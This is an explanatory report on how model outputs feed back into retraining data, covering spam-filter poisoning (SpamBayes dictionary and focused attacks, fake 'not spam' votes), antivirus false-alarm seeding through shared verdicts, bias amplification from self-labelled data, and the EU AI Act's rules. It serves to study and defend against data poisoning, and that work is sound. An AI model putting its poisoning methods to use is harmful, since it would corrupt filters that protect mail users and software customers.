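# Feedback loops from model outputs into retraining data, and consistent pre-processing between training and use

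## How outputs return as training data, and why pre-processing matters

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples. A learning method adjusts the numbers inside the model until its answers fit the examples engineers supply. Most commercial models change after release. The Google engineer Martin Zinkevich notes in *Rules of Machine Learning*, his guide for practitioners, that advertising systems handle new advertisements every day and need daily updates. The easiest source of fresh examples to obtain is usually the record of what the current version has done. A *feedback loop* here is a path by which a model's outputs, or people's reactions to them, enter its *retraining set*, the data used to train its next version.

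Because of this feedback loop, someone who can only send inputs to a model may still be able to shape what the next version learns. This is a form of *data poisoning*, the deliberate manipulation of training data to change what a model learns.

Another weak point is *pre-processing*, the steps that turn raw data into the numbers a model receives, such as decoding a file, resizing an image, scaling a measurement, or splitting text into tokens (the pieces, often parts of words, that a language model reads and writes). Engineers have to pre-process every live input the same way they pre-processed the training data. If the two procedures differ, the model receives inputs of a kind it wasn't trained on, and the data later used for retraining may not match what the model received.

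### One photograph's route through a system

In an invented example, an online marketplace uses a model to keep weapons out of its listings. A seller uploads a photograph of a kitchen knife. The file is the raw data. The marketplace's servers decode it into a grid of pixels, shrink the grid to the model's input size and rescale the brightness values to a fixed range. The model turns those numbers into a score, say 0.91 for "weapon", and a rule removes any listing that scores above 0.8. The servers log all this, along with whatever happens next, such as an appeal from the seller or a buyer's complaint about a listing that stayed up.

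At the end of the month, the engineers build the retraining set from examples in the log. Human reviewers have checked some of the photographs. For the rest, the engineers use the model's own verdict as the correct answer, which makes them *self-labelled data*. The engineers pre-process the whole set, train a new model on it, and test the new model before replacing the old one.

An outsider can influence this route at several points. The seller chooses the photograph and can alter it. Buyers, or accounts posing as buyers, file the complaints and appeals that engineers later treat as evidence of the right answer. If the marketplace also collects pictures from the open web, anyone can publish pictures that it may collect. An attacker who can supply the log's contents in these ways has little need to break in and edit it directly.

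Pre-processing runs at least twice, at upload and again when the engineers assemble the retraining set. If the log keeps the original file, the training code has to repeat the decoding and shrinking exactly. If it keeps the shrunken copy, the training code may shrink or compress that copy a second time. In either case, the retraining set can pair the model's old output with a version of the photograph that the live model never received.

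The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), which studies the security of machine learning systems, mapped a general version of this route. *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020) divides a generic system into nine parts: raw data in the world, dataset assembly, datasets, the learning algorithm, evaluation, inputs, the model, the inference algorithm and outputs. It gives pre-processing for training its own place under dataset assembly, but covers pre-processing for live use only with a remark under inputs that live data will likely go through similar steps. Many problems with pre-processing come from assuming that the steps are similar without checking.

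### Fooling one prediction and changing later ones

*Training* is the stage at which the learning method adjusts the model. *Serving*, also called inference, is running the trained model on live inputs. Operators can update a deployed model in two broad ways. With *retraining on a schedule*, engineers replace the model every day, week or quarter, and it stays frozen between updates. With *online learning*, the model keeps adjusting while in use, sometimes after every input.

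McGraw and his co-authors contrast online systems with "offline" ones, which engineers train once and then freeze. In 2020 they wrote that most common systems are offline, especially classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories). They see some security advantage in this, because an online system stays open to attacks through its data for longer. Scheduled retraining falls between the two. The marketplace's model is frozen on any given day, but over a year it is a slow online learner. The delay gives the engineers time to inspect the data, but the model's outputs can still return as training data.

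The timing matters because manipulated inputs can do two kinds of damage. Suppose the seller adds a faint pattern to the knife photograph and the model lets it through. This input is an *adversarial example*, and it fools only a single prediction, so an unaltered photograph of the same knife would still trigger a removal. Now suppose the altered photograph enters the retraining set as an example of a harmless object, along with a few hundred others like it. The next model may pass unaltered photographs of knives, even from sellers who have never heard of the attack. McGraw and colleagues likewise write that manipulating an input compromises a system's behaviour towards that input, while manipulating training data compromises its behaviour towards future ones. They add that in online learning the live inputs and the training data may not be distinct. In a feedback loop, one upload can therefore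 do both kinds of damage, even if the seller only wanted to get that photograph past the model.

### Two entries on a list, one name at Google

The BIML analysis lists 78 risks, and its entries on inputs end with the two subjects of this report. "Looped input" is the risk that a system's output enters the world and returns as input. According to the entry, the output sometimes ends up in training data too. The analysis raises the same concern under raw data and under outputs. It advises looking for loops in data streams and avoiding them, and warns that they can form unnoticed wherever a system both publishes its output and collects public data. Google Translate, for example, reportedly trained on its own translations.

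In its two-sentence entry on "pre-processing replication", the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning writes that live input deserves the same care as training data and that this may be "difficult for a number of reasons". It gives no reasons and no countermeasure. The institute's top ten risks include data poisoning and the manipulation of online systems, but do not name pre-processing replication or feedback loops. Its *BIML Results* page records a January 2024 follow-up that adapts the list to large language models and identifies 81 risks.

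One of the missing reasons is easy to supply from Zinkevich. Training is a batch job. The engineers have all the examples in front of them and can combine steps across the whole set, for instance by joining it to a table of product data in one operation. Serving has to deal with each request as it arrives, with a separate lookup every time. So the two tasks invite two programs, possibly in two programming languages, and then somebody has to keep the programs in agreement. (Google's rules for doing so belong to a later section.)

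Zinkevich's name for the resulting trouble is *training-serving skew*, a difference between a model's performance in training and its performance in serving. He gives three causes:

- a discrepancy in how the training and serving pipelines handle data;
- a change in the data between training and serving;
- a feedback loop between the model and the algorithm.

In the marketplace, the servers and the training code might shrink photographs by different methods. Sellers might start listing a type of knife that did not exist when the engineers gathered their examples. Or the model might remove nearly every listing that shows a blade against a white background, so that buyers can't comment on those listings and the log fills with the kinds of listings the model already tended to allow.

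A single name for these causes is useful in practice because an engineer who finds that a model does worse in use than in testing does not yet know which cause is responsible. Zinkevich's main recommendation is to monitor for the gap itself. But measuring the gap can miss some feedback loops. If the model's own outputs serve as the correct answers in both the training and test data, a model that repeats its old mistakes will score very well on both, and no skew will show. The causes also need different remedies. Running identical pre-processing code in training and use eliminates a data-handling discrepancy but does not affect a feedback loop.

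### Direct and hidden loops

Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google had described the loops more closely in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper about maintenance costs, not attackers. They observe that live systems that update over time often influence their own behaviour, which makes it hard to predict before release what a model will do.

In a *direct* feedback loop, a model influences the selection of its own future training data. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) calls this an "ML model feedback loop" and gives the standard cases. A hiring algorithm gets performance data only for people the company hired, a lender gets repayment data only for people it gave loans to, and a predictive policing system records crime only in the neighbourhoods that officers patrol. The labels in these examples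 can be perfectly accurate, since the borrower did or did not repay, but the selection of examples is distorted. In self-labelled data, the labels may also be wrong.

In theory, direct loops can be remedied with bandit algorithms, which deliberately try options with uncertain results to learn from them. Sculley and colleagues warn that these algorithms may not scale to the number of possible actions in real problems. They suggest adding some randomness to the system's choices or shielding part of the data from the model's influence. One way to shield data is to use *held-out traffic*, a small random share of live inputs to which the operator does not apply the model's decisions, so that their labels are unbiased.

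*Hidden* feedback loops, in which two systems influence each other through the world, are harder. One system might choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews beside them. An improvement to either changes what users click, and both systems train on those clicks. The systems can belong to different companies. Sculley and his co-authors give the example of two investment firms whose stock-prediction models respond to each other's trades, including trades caused by bugs. They also trace some hidden loops to "undeclared consumers", systems that read another model's predictions from a shared file or log without its owners knowing. The marketplace could easily acquire such a loop. Suppose the search team finds the weapon score in the log and uses it to push doubtful listings down the page. Fewer buyers see those listings, so fewer complain, and at the end of the month the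 lack of complaints goes into the retraining set as a sign that the listings were harmless.

The paper adds that every kind of loop is harder to detect when it works gradually, as it may when the operator seldom updates the model. This seems to conflict with the BIML view that frozen models are safer, but both can be right. A model that rarely changes gives an attacker fewer chances to manipulate it, but also delays the first visible effect of a manipulation by months.

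Feedback loops are not always harmful. Pagan and colleagues analyse them using the mathematics of dynamical systems, a field in which feedback is often desirable, and find that loops can perpetuate, reinforce or even reduce a bias. They also surveyed 24 papers on algorithmic fairness. Some covered strategic behaviour by the people a system judges, such as changing their observable characteristics to get a better decision, but none covered such behaviour working through the retraining data. Evidence on attacks through retraining data comes mostly from security research.

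### A small model of a loop under attack

How much a feedback loop matters depends heavily on the *model share*, λ, which is the fraction of a retraining set that is self-labelled or model-generated. The short algebraic example below illustrates why, but does not describe any real system.

Let b(t) be the model's error rate after t rounds of retraining. Human labels have an error rate h. In each round an attacker adds a to the error rate of the retraining set, in percentage points. Then

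b(t+1) = (1 − λ)h + λb(t) + a

The human-labelled share contributes its usual errors, the self-labelled share contributes the current model's errors, and the attacker contributes the rest. Take h = 2%, a = 1 point and λ = 0.8, and start the model at the human error rate. The rate goes from 2% to 3%, then 3.8%, then 4.44%. It keeps rising by smaller and smaller steps, because each round passes on only four fifths of the excess that the model has already picked up. To find where it settles, set b(t+1) equal to b(t) and solve, which gives

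b = h + a/(1 − λ)

or 7% with these numbers. Without a loop the same attacker, spending the same effort every round, would hold the error rate at 3%. The factor 1/(1 − λ) measures what the loop adds, and here it turns one point of damage into five.

Recovery follows the same arithmetic. When the attack stops, the excess over h shrinks by a fifth each round, so the rate falls from 7% to 6%, then to 5.2%, then to 4.56%. An attacker who adds one point in a single round and then leaves causes five points of excess error in total, spread thinly over all the later rounds. Both effects get much worse as people label less of the data:

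| Model share λ | Error rate under constant attack | Rounds after the attack until half the excess or less remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 1 |
| 0.8 | 7% | 4 |
| 0.95 | 22% | 14 |

When λ = 1, no human labels remain and the equation has no fixed point. The rate rises by a in every round of the attack, and after the attack stops, it stays at the level it reached.

With a = 0 the rate starts at 2% and stays there, so in this model the loop creates no errors by itself. It preserves and accumulates errors from elsewhere, which need not come from an attacker. A pre-processing fault that spoiled one more label in every hundred each time logged data came back for training would have the same effect as a = 1, including the eventual five-point loss.

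These numbers rest on two strong assumptions: that each round trains only on its own data, and that the model exactly copies the error rate of its labels. Many operators keep old examples. If the retraining set grows by an equal batch each round, the error rate approaches the same 7% far more slowly, and also recovers more slowly. A real model may learn to ignore randomly scattered mistakes, in which case the equation overestimates the error rate. It may also extend a consistent mistake to similar inputs, and attackers have good reason to make their mistakes consistent.

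### The European rule

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which sets accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems, also covers feedback loops. High-risk systems are, broadly, those in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and toys, and those that pose significant risks in areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. Ordinary spam filters do not fall into either group. According to paragraph 4, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after they reach the market must design them to eliminate or minimise the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Providers must also take suitable steps to counter any such loops that remain.

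The wording refers to input, not training data, though the restriction to systems that continue to learn makes little sense unless the two overlap. It does not make clear whether a model that is frozen between scheduled updates "continues to learn". It also includes no specific requirement for consistent pre-processing. The closest is the general requirement, at the start of the same paragraph, for resilience against errors, faults or inconsistencies within the system.

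Deliberate manipulation comes under paragraph 5, which calls for measures against data poisoning and adversarial examples where appropriate. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read paragraph 4, on robustness, as covering unintentional problems and paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, as covering intentional ones. They call the split artificial, since the EU's older Cybersecurity Act covers both under one term. A poisoned feedback loop is hard to place in either category because the attacker's contribution is intentional, but the loop that amplifies it is an ordinary design feature. A provider who treated the two as separate compliance tasks could easily underestimate both.

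These obligations, originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, are not yet binding. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in the listed areas of use and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products, on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market by the applicable date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The amended article does not specify whether routine retraining counts as a significant change in design.

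## Spam and malware filters that learn from verdicts

A spam filter sends each incoming message to the inbox or a spam folder, or discards it. Spammers keep changing what they send, so operators retrain these filters often; Zinkevich recommends doing so at least daily. Much of the new training data comes from recipients, who can report a message in the inbox as spam or mark one in the spam folder as "not spam".

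These corrections cover the mail unevenly. A user who finds an advertisement in the inbox may report it, but one whose job offer went to the spam folder probably doesn't know there is anything to correct. This is the *selective labels* problem, in which a system's own decisions determine which cases get a true answer. *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007) warns that it can cripple classic learning methods that adjust a model only after a mistake. If users never open the spam folder, every correction concerns spam that the filter delivered. Each correction pushes the filter towards blocking more mail, and there are no corrections to counter this when it blocks good mail.

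Around 2007, Gmail engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen wrote in *The War Against Spam* that many users seldom or never report anything, and that a large number hardly ever look in the spam folder. The engineers therefore had to guess whether most messages were spam, and the obvious guess is that unreported mail is good. Under that assumption, if 30% of recipients reported a new kind of spam, the other 70% of the copies would enter the retraining set as examples of good mail. Google used various rules of thumb in choosing training messages to limit this.

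Gmail also kept a reputation score for each sending address and domain, based on how much spam and how much good mail had come from it. Those counts included the filter's own classifications as well as users' clicks, and mail from senders with very low scores went straight to spam. So a sender whom the filter misjudged could lose reputation and become more likely to be misjudged again. One possible remedy was to list the messages in the spam folder from most to least suspicious, which would put the most likely mistakes at the end and encourage users to report them. Taylor and his co-authors point out that such a list would also be very useful to spammers, who regularly test whether their messages get through.

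Besides testing a filter, spammers can influence what it learns, because anyone can send it any amount of mail and choose every word. A lender with the same gap in its data has less of this problem, because most of its applicants just want loans.

### Poisoning a filter with correctly labelled spam

In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, worked out how much damage a sender could do this way. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* describes their attacks on SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads. They assumed that an organisation retrains the filter periodically, for instance every week, on all the mail its staff receive.

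SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 (typical of good mail, or "ham") and 1 (typical of spam). If s(w) is the fraction of spam messages in the training set that contain the word w, and h(w) is the fraction of ham messages that contain it, the raw score is

P(w) = s(w) / (s(w) + h(w))

The filter moves a word's score towards a default value if the word appears in few training messages. To score a new message, it combines the scores of up to 150 words, choosing those furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. By default, it labels messages scoring up to 0.15 as ham, those above 0.9 as spam, and the rest as "unsure".

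The attacker sends messages full of ordinary words. Because the messages are unsolicited junk, they enter the training set labelled as spam, and each of those words then appears in more spam than before. The calculation below, which omits the adjustment for rare words, shows the effect on three invented words in a training set of 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages. The attacker adds 101 messages, or 1% of the new total, each containing all three words.

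| Messages containing the word before the attack | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ham, 100 spam | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 100 ham, 10 spam | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| 10 ham, 1 spam | 0.09 | 0.91 |

The most common word's score barely changes. The middle word's score falls in the range that SpamBayes ignores, so the word no longer helps a good message, and the rarest word now counts heavily against any message that contains it. Sending a whole dictionary benefits the attacker because most words in a language are rare.

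Nelson and his colleagues tried this with an English spelling dictionary of 98,568 words and then with the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, a network of discussion groups. The Usenet list worked better because it included slang and common misspellings. When the attacker controlled 1% of the training messages, this list made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate email. The researchers judged that most users would be better off without the filter at that error rate, and a spammer gains if they turn it off.

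The 1% figure understates the size of the attack, as the paper acknowledges, because each attack message is very large. When attack messages made up 2% of the training set, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail together. An operator who monitored or capped message size would have a fair chance of noticing the attack.

A *focused attack* needs far fewer words. The paper's example is a contractor who wants a customer to miss a competitor's bid, and who therefore sends the customer spam containing the competitor's name, its products and its employees. In tests on 20 target messages, with 300 attack messages added to a 5,000-message inbox, the filter changed its verdict on 60% of the targets even when the attacker had guessed only 30% of their words. (The paper gives the 300 messages as 16% of the original training mail, though 300 is 6% of 5,000.)

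Careful labelling would not have prevented any of this, since the attack messages really are spam. The researchers restricted the attacker by assuming that attack mail always enters the training set as spam. They note that getting some of it labelled as ham could allow stronger attacks.

Their main defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), measures each message's effect on the filter before accepting it for training. It draws 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random from existing mail, trains one filter on the 20 and another on the same 20 plus the candidate, and compares their mistakes on the 50. It repeats this five times and averages the results. Every dictionary-attack message reduced the number of correctly classified ham messages by at least 6.8 on average, while none of the 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by more than 4.4. A cut-off between those values caught all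 the attack messages and rejected none of the ordinary spam.

The result is clean, but the experiment was small. In a training set of 20, one extra message has a large effect, which makes that effect easy to measure but also explains why ordinary spam could do nearly two thirds as much harm as an attack message. The test also requires several small training runs for every candidate. RONI failed completely against focused attacks, because they target a message that has not arrived yet and so can't be among the 50 test messages. In a feedback loop, if an already poisoned filter labeled the test messages, RONI may favor candidates that agree with that filter's mistakes.

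The group also tried resetting the cut-offs between ham, unsure and spam after each retraining. This kept ham from being classed as spam, but with 1% attack mail, almost all the real spam was classed as unsure.

All these tests retrain the filter only once, so they measure the effect an attacker can have in one round but not what the filter's own verdicts would add over later rounds.

### Votes from false accounts

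The SpamBayes attacker makes a filter block too much. A spammer who wants mail delivered can instead abuse the "not spam" button by opening accounts with the mail provider, sending spam to them and using each account to vote that the spam is legitimate. In a 2010 lawsuit, Microsoft accused a Connecticut spammer, Boris Mizhen, and several of his companies of using phony accounts in this way (Virus Bulletin, *Microsoft sues alleged spammer for gaming Hotmail's spam filter*, 2010). *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) describes spammers using bots to cast such votes from large collections of hijacked accounts, which have the advantage of belonging to real people. It reports that the false votes let a spammer's network addresses keep sending for longer.

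Selective labels reduce the number of false votes an attacker needs. Honest users rarely visit the spam folder, so they cast few "not spam" votes, and a modest number of false ones can make up much of the evidence about blocked mail. An operator who gave "not spam" votes extra weight because they were scarce would help the attacker.

Elie Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, writes in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly report huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter. He counts at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He calls the tactic *model skewing* because it aims to shift the boundary between what the classifier accepts and what it rejects.

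This is good evidence that attackers repeatedly try to poison a major filter through its feedback channel, but much weaker evidence about whether they succeed. Bursztein doesn't say how many reports or accounts were involved, how Google distinguished an attack from a burst of ordinary clicks, whether any retrained model got worse, or whether more spam reached users. Google had reason not to publish such details, since spammers would have learned from them how close they came to succeeding.

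He recommends several protections but doesn't say which of them Gmail used against the four attempts. Operators can limit how many training examples any one user or network address contributes, or give each further report from the same source less weight. They can run a new model alongside the old one on the same traffic to see how far their verdicts differ. They can also keep a "golden" set of attacks and normal messages that every new model must classify correctly before release. A cap on contributions is much less effective against someone who controls thousands of accounts, and comparison with the previous model can miss a slow drift in which each version differs only slightly from the last. The golden set avoids that second weakness because it stays the same across versions, but it only covers the kinds of mail that somebody thought to include.

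False reports can also target legitimate senders. Bursztein describes competitors and people seeking revenge who report good content as abusive, and advises operators not to let such reports trigger a penalty by themselves. (Ratings of a chat model's answers can be poisoned in a similar way, as a later section explains.)

It is uncertain how far the old experiments apply to current filters. By 2018 Gmail combined a reputation system, a large linear classifier, a deep-learning classifier and other components, so an attacker who corrupted one of them would still have to get past the others. The 36% figure comes from SpamBayes, which relies on word scores alone, and shouldn't be applied to filters like Gmail's. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) estimates the risk for each system separately, combining a questionnaire about how the system is deployed with a database of published attack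 results to rank the threats. Its six test cases include an email security system. Because the success rates come from earlier studies, a high rank for poisoning would indicate that the attack has worked under comparable conditions, but would not measure its effect on a filter in use today.

### How one company's false alarm became everybody's

Antivirus software does the same task with files instead of messages, but its feedback loop ran between companies. VirusTotal, a Google-owned service, runs each uploaded file through many companies' scanners, displays the verdicts and shares suspicious files with the industry. A company that sees ten rivals flag a file can use their verdicts as a hint, or it can flag the file without analyzing it.

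Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company, tested how common such copying was. Securelist's *On the way to better testing* first describes an earlier trial by a German computer magazine, which created a harmless file, asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for it, and then uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners were flagging the file. Around the start of 2010, Kaspersky repeated the test with 20 harmless files. It labelled ten as malicious and uploaded all 20 several times over the next few days. After ten days, other companies were flagging all ten falsely labelled files, with up to 14 companies detecting them.

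"Up to 14" is a maximum, and several of those companies flagged only one or two of the files, according to a reply from the rival company ESET, WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010). Kaspersky conceded that some detections probably came from over-sensitive scanners. The ten unlabelled files could have shown how many did, because there was no Kaspersky detection of those files to copy, but Kaspersky's account gives no results for them. The magazine's test had no comparison file, though it is hard to see why more than 20 scanners would independently flag the same harmless file.

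Kaspersky blamed the copying on the way magazines tested antivirus products. Some tests used hundreds of thousands of files, too many to check by hand, so the testers decided which were malicious partly by what most scanners flagged. A company that correctly left a harmless file alone would lose marks if most others had flagged it. Because copied verdicts helped determine the correct answers, a company with more false alarms could appear more accurate. Once several companies have copied a verdict, the next one to check finds what looks like independent agreement, and the copies can remain even after the original company withdraws its detection.

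Some of these companies may have copied verdicts straight into a list of known bad files without retraining a model. This is still a feedback loop in the wider sense, and the same shared verdicts are a tempting source of labels for anyone who trains a model.

In August 2015 Reuters reported a much more serious allegation. Two anonymous former Kaspersky employees said the company had deliberately caused false alarms at rivals including Microsoft, AVG and Avast, on and off for more than ten years, mostly between 2009 and 2013. In one technique they described, engineers inserted malicious code into a common piece of software and sent the altered file anonymously to VirusTotal. Rivals would correctly flag that file, but scanners that relied on similarity might then also flag the clean original and disable it on customers' computers.

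Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false". It said that the 2010 test was a one-time experiment with harmless files, that it had publicized the test itself, and that an unknown party had caused false alarms in Kaspersky's own products in 2012. The chief executive of Dr.Web, another Russian company, told Krebs on Security (2015) that both his firm and Kaspersky had experimented with ways to expose vendors who blindly accepted shared verdicts. His account supports the existence of tests, which Kaspersky never disputed, but doesn't establish sabotage.

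The evidence that somebody carried out such attacks is firmer. Dennis Batchelder, who directed Microsoft's antimalware research, told Reuters that in March 2013 Microsoft's antivirus program quarantined harmless printer code because the code resembled a doctored copy that Microsoft had earlier ruled malicious. Over the following months, his team found thousands of good files that someone had altered to look bad. AVG's former technology chief described waves of bad samples, usually four a year, over about four years. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer incident, and nobody has publicly identified who was responsible.

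The doctored files work much like the dictionary spam. In both cases the attacker attaches ordinary material to something that deserves a bad label, and the filter extends the label to ordinary material elsewhere. Better analysts would not help much, since they would label the doctored printer file as malicious too. Trusting each other less seems to have helped the antivirus companies. Security executives told Reuters that false alarms had become a much smaller problem by 2015, partly because companies no longer accepted a competitor's verdict without question. That year VirusTotal (2015) also began asking large software developers to share the files in their catalogues, which gives scanners a source of known good files that doesn't depend on anybody's verdict.

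### What held-out traffic can and cannot fix

Held-out traffic, which is delivered without filtering, lets a filter's operator collect labels for mail that users would otherwise never see. In Zinkevich's example, a filter blocks 75% of bad messages, and the operator holds out a random 1% of all traffic and trains on it. The filter still blocks at least 74% of the bad messages (99% of 75% is 74.25%), and recipients can identify good messages that it would otherwise have blocked.

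Zinkevich adds that the method becomes less viable once a filter blocks 95% or more. He doesn't give the reason, but the arithmetic suggests one. What users notice is the spam that arrives, and the better the filter, the larger the share of that spam which comes from the sample:

| Spam blocked without the sample | Spam delivered without it | Spam delivered with a 1% sample | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
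| 75% | 25% | 25.75% | 3% |
| 95% | 5% | 5.95% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1.1% | about elevenfold |

If the sample is used only to measure a filter's performance, Zinkevich suggests making it much smaller, such as 0.1% or even 0.001% of traffic. Ten thousand examples are enough for an accurate estimate, and a large provider would collect them quickly.

Hotmail collected such labels without exposing people to unmarked spam. *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (Chang, Yih and McCann, 2008) describes a programme that polled over 200,000 volunteers daily. It selected messages at random from each volunteer's incoming mail, including mail bound for the junk folder or for deletion, and sent the volunteer a special copy of each with a request to label it as good or spam. The sample excluded mail that Hotmail deleted at once, such as messages from known spammers on its block lists, so the labels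 could not reveal a legitimate sender who had been put on a block list by mistake.

Even honest recipients often disagreed about what was spam. Chang and colleagues grouped near-identical messages from April and May 2007 and found that at least 8% of all the mail belonged to mailings that between 20% and 80% of recipients called spam. Newsletters and shop advertisements are typical examples. An operator therefore can't treat disagreement as a sign of fraud, and dishonest votes on a borderline mailing may look like a difference in taste.

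Held-out traffic gives only limited protection against a deliberate attacker. If 1% of incoming mail is dictionary spam, about 1% of a random sample will be too, and it will distort the filter's word scores as before, even though it is correctly labelled. Random selection also doesn't exclude false accounts. If an attacker controls 1% of a provider's accounts and labels every sampled message those accounts receive, while honest users label one in twenty, the attacker supplies about 17% of the labels.

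Hotmail's rules would limit this somewhat. Each volunteer got at most one request a day, and the provider chose the message, so an attacker could not direct a thousand votes at one campaign. Held-out labels also keep the filter's old verdicts out of the retraining set, so an attacker's votes still get in but the loop doesn't multiply them.

The sample is more useful for detecting attacks. It would quickly reveal a dictionary attack that made a filter reject a third of good mail, because recipients would accept many messages that the filter would have blocked. It would probably miss a focused attack, because the competitor's bid has only a 1% chance of falling into the sample, and if it does, the customer receives it and has no reason to suspect a problem.

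## Classifiers trained on labels they produced themselves

Recipients' clicks give a spam filter at least some outside evidence about its classifications, but other classifiers get less. For example, a photo service might suggest tags for new pictures, and many users might accept them without looking. The pictures then go online with nothing to distinguish the model's tags from ones that people chose. When the service later collects tagged pictures from the web to train its next model, the training data includes tags that its earlier model produced.

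*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) uses a tagging service like this as its main example. It follows such loops through many rounds of retraining, whereas the SpamBayes experiments covered only one. There is no attacker in these loops, so any harm comes from the training itself.

### Adding self-labelled data round after round

Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a first model on a set of human-labelled examples.
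2. Collect m new examples with human labels, and k new inputs that the current model labels.
3. Add both batches to everything collected so far, and train a new model from scratch on the whole set.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new model.

To measure bias, they choose a number φ(x, y) that depends on an input x and its label y. For the tagging service, φ could be 1 when the tag is "nurse" and 0 otherwise, so that its average is the fraction of pictures tagged "nurse". The *bias amplification* after t rounds is the gap between the average under human labels and the average under the labels that the current model, f(t), gives to the same kind of inputs:

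| E[φ(x, y)] − E[φ(x, f(t)(x))] |

Here E stands for the average. If people tag 67% of the pictures "nurse" and the model tags 75%, the amplification is 8 percentage points. Because the measure compares only totals, a model that mistook ten nurses for doctors and ten doctors for nurses would score zero.

Now suppose that training shifts this average by at most δ. With δ at 2 points, for instance, a model trained on data with 70% nurses will tag between 68% and 72% of new pictures "nurse". Taori and Hashimoto call such a training method *consistently calibrated*, and they prove that the amplification then never exceeds

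δ(m + k)/m

however many rounds the loop runs. To see where the limit comes from, let b be the excess bias in the training set. A model trained on that set has an excess of at most b + δ. In the next round the k self-labelled examples bring in that excess, while the m human-labelled ones bring in none. The training set stops getting worse when the new batch is exactly as biased as the old data, which happens when b = kδ/m. The final training step adds another δ, and the sum is δ(m + k)/m.

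The proof assumes that the limit δ holds for any labelling of the same kind of inputs, including the distorted labellings the loop produces, and that δ does not grow as the training set grows. It also assumes that new inputs and new human labels follow the same pattern in every round. Finally, it assumes that the whole training set is drawn afresh each round instead of being added to, a simplification the authors expect to matter little for large sets.

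A fraction λ = k/(m + k) of each new batch is self-labelled, so (m + k)/m equals 1/(1 − λ), the factor in the earlier linear loop model. In that model, the factor multiplied errors that an attacker or a fault introduced. Here each training run can itself add bias of up to δ, so bias can build up even when nobody interferes and every human label is correct.

### Why picking the likeliest label is unstable

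The size of δ depends on how a model labels ambiguous cases. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photographs of women who work in healthcare, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, with nothing in the picture to show which is which. A model that always picks the likeliest label tags all of them "nurse". If this model labels 80% of the next batch, 93% of that batch will be labelled "nurse" (67% of one fifth and 100% of the rest), which gives the next model even less evidence for "doctor".

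A model that instead picks "nurse" at random two thirds of the time leaves the proportion in the data unchanged. It mislabels as many nurses as doctors, so the mistakes cancel in the total. However, it is right for only 56% of these pictures, while a model that always answers "nurse" is right for 67%. An operator who selects models by accuracy will therefore choose the one that always answers "nurse", which makes the loop unstable.

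Many ordinary classifiers are more stable than one would expect, given that they output the most likely label. Earlier research found that neural networks trained until they fit every training label often reproduce the label frequencies of their training data on new inputs, a pattern known as *distributional generalization*. Roughly, such a network behaves like a model that copies the label of the most similar photograph it has memorised. If a third of the memorised photographs are labelled "doctor", about a third of the new ones will be too. The general claim is still a conjecture, and it covers only frequencies within groups that the network can reliably tell apart.

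### Accuracy can rise while bias grows

In their first experiment, Taori and Hashimoto used small pictures in ten classes and made half of them dogs, nine times as many as in any other class. They began with 50,000 pictures and added a batch of 5,000 in each of 90 rounds. When the model labelled 80% of each batch, the share of its answers that were "dog" rose by 0.8 percentage points and its accuracy rose by 1.6 points. When it labelled half of each batch, the share rose by 0.3 points and accuracy by 2.4. Accuracy improved because the training set had become ten times as large, so checking accuracy alone before each release would not have revealed the shift towards "dog".

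The drift is small, as one would expect from a network that reproduces label frequencies. The growing dataset also helped to keep it small. When the researchers trained each new model on a random 50,000 of the accumulated pictures, the bias grew more and came closer to the theoretical limit. (The "human" labels in this experiment came from another classifier, since nobody had labelled millions of synthetic pictures by hand.)

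The second experiment went much worse. It used imSitu, a set of photographs of activities such as cooking and jumping, in which the model has to name the activity and the people and objects involved. For activities where women made up 60% to 80% of the people in the data (about 70% on average), the first model already answered "female" 90% of the time, before any feedback. After 16 rounds, this rose to 97% when 80% of each batch was self-labelled, and to 95% when half was. For activities where women made up 20% to 40% of the people, the bias was towards men, and the share of "female" answers fell below 10%.

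With δ at about 20 points, the bound is useless here. Even in the milder setting, it allows an excess of 40 points, which would take the share of women to 110%. More human labels made little difference because most of the distortion existed before the loop began. An operator here would gain more from a better-calibrated first model than from a larger labelling budget.

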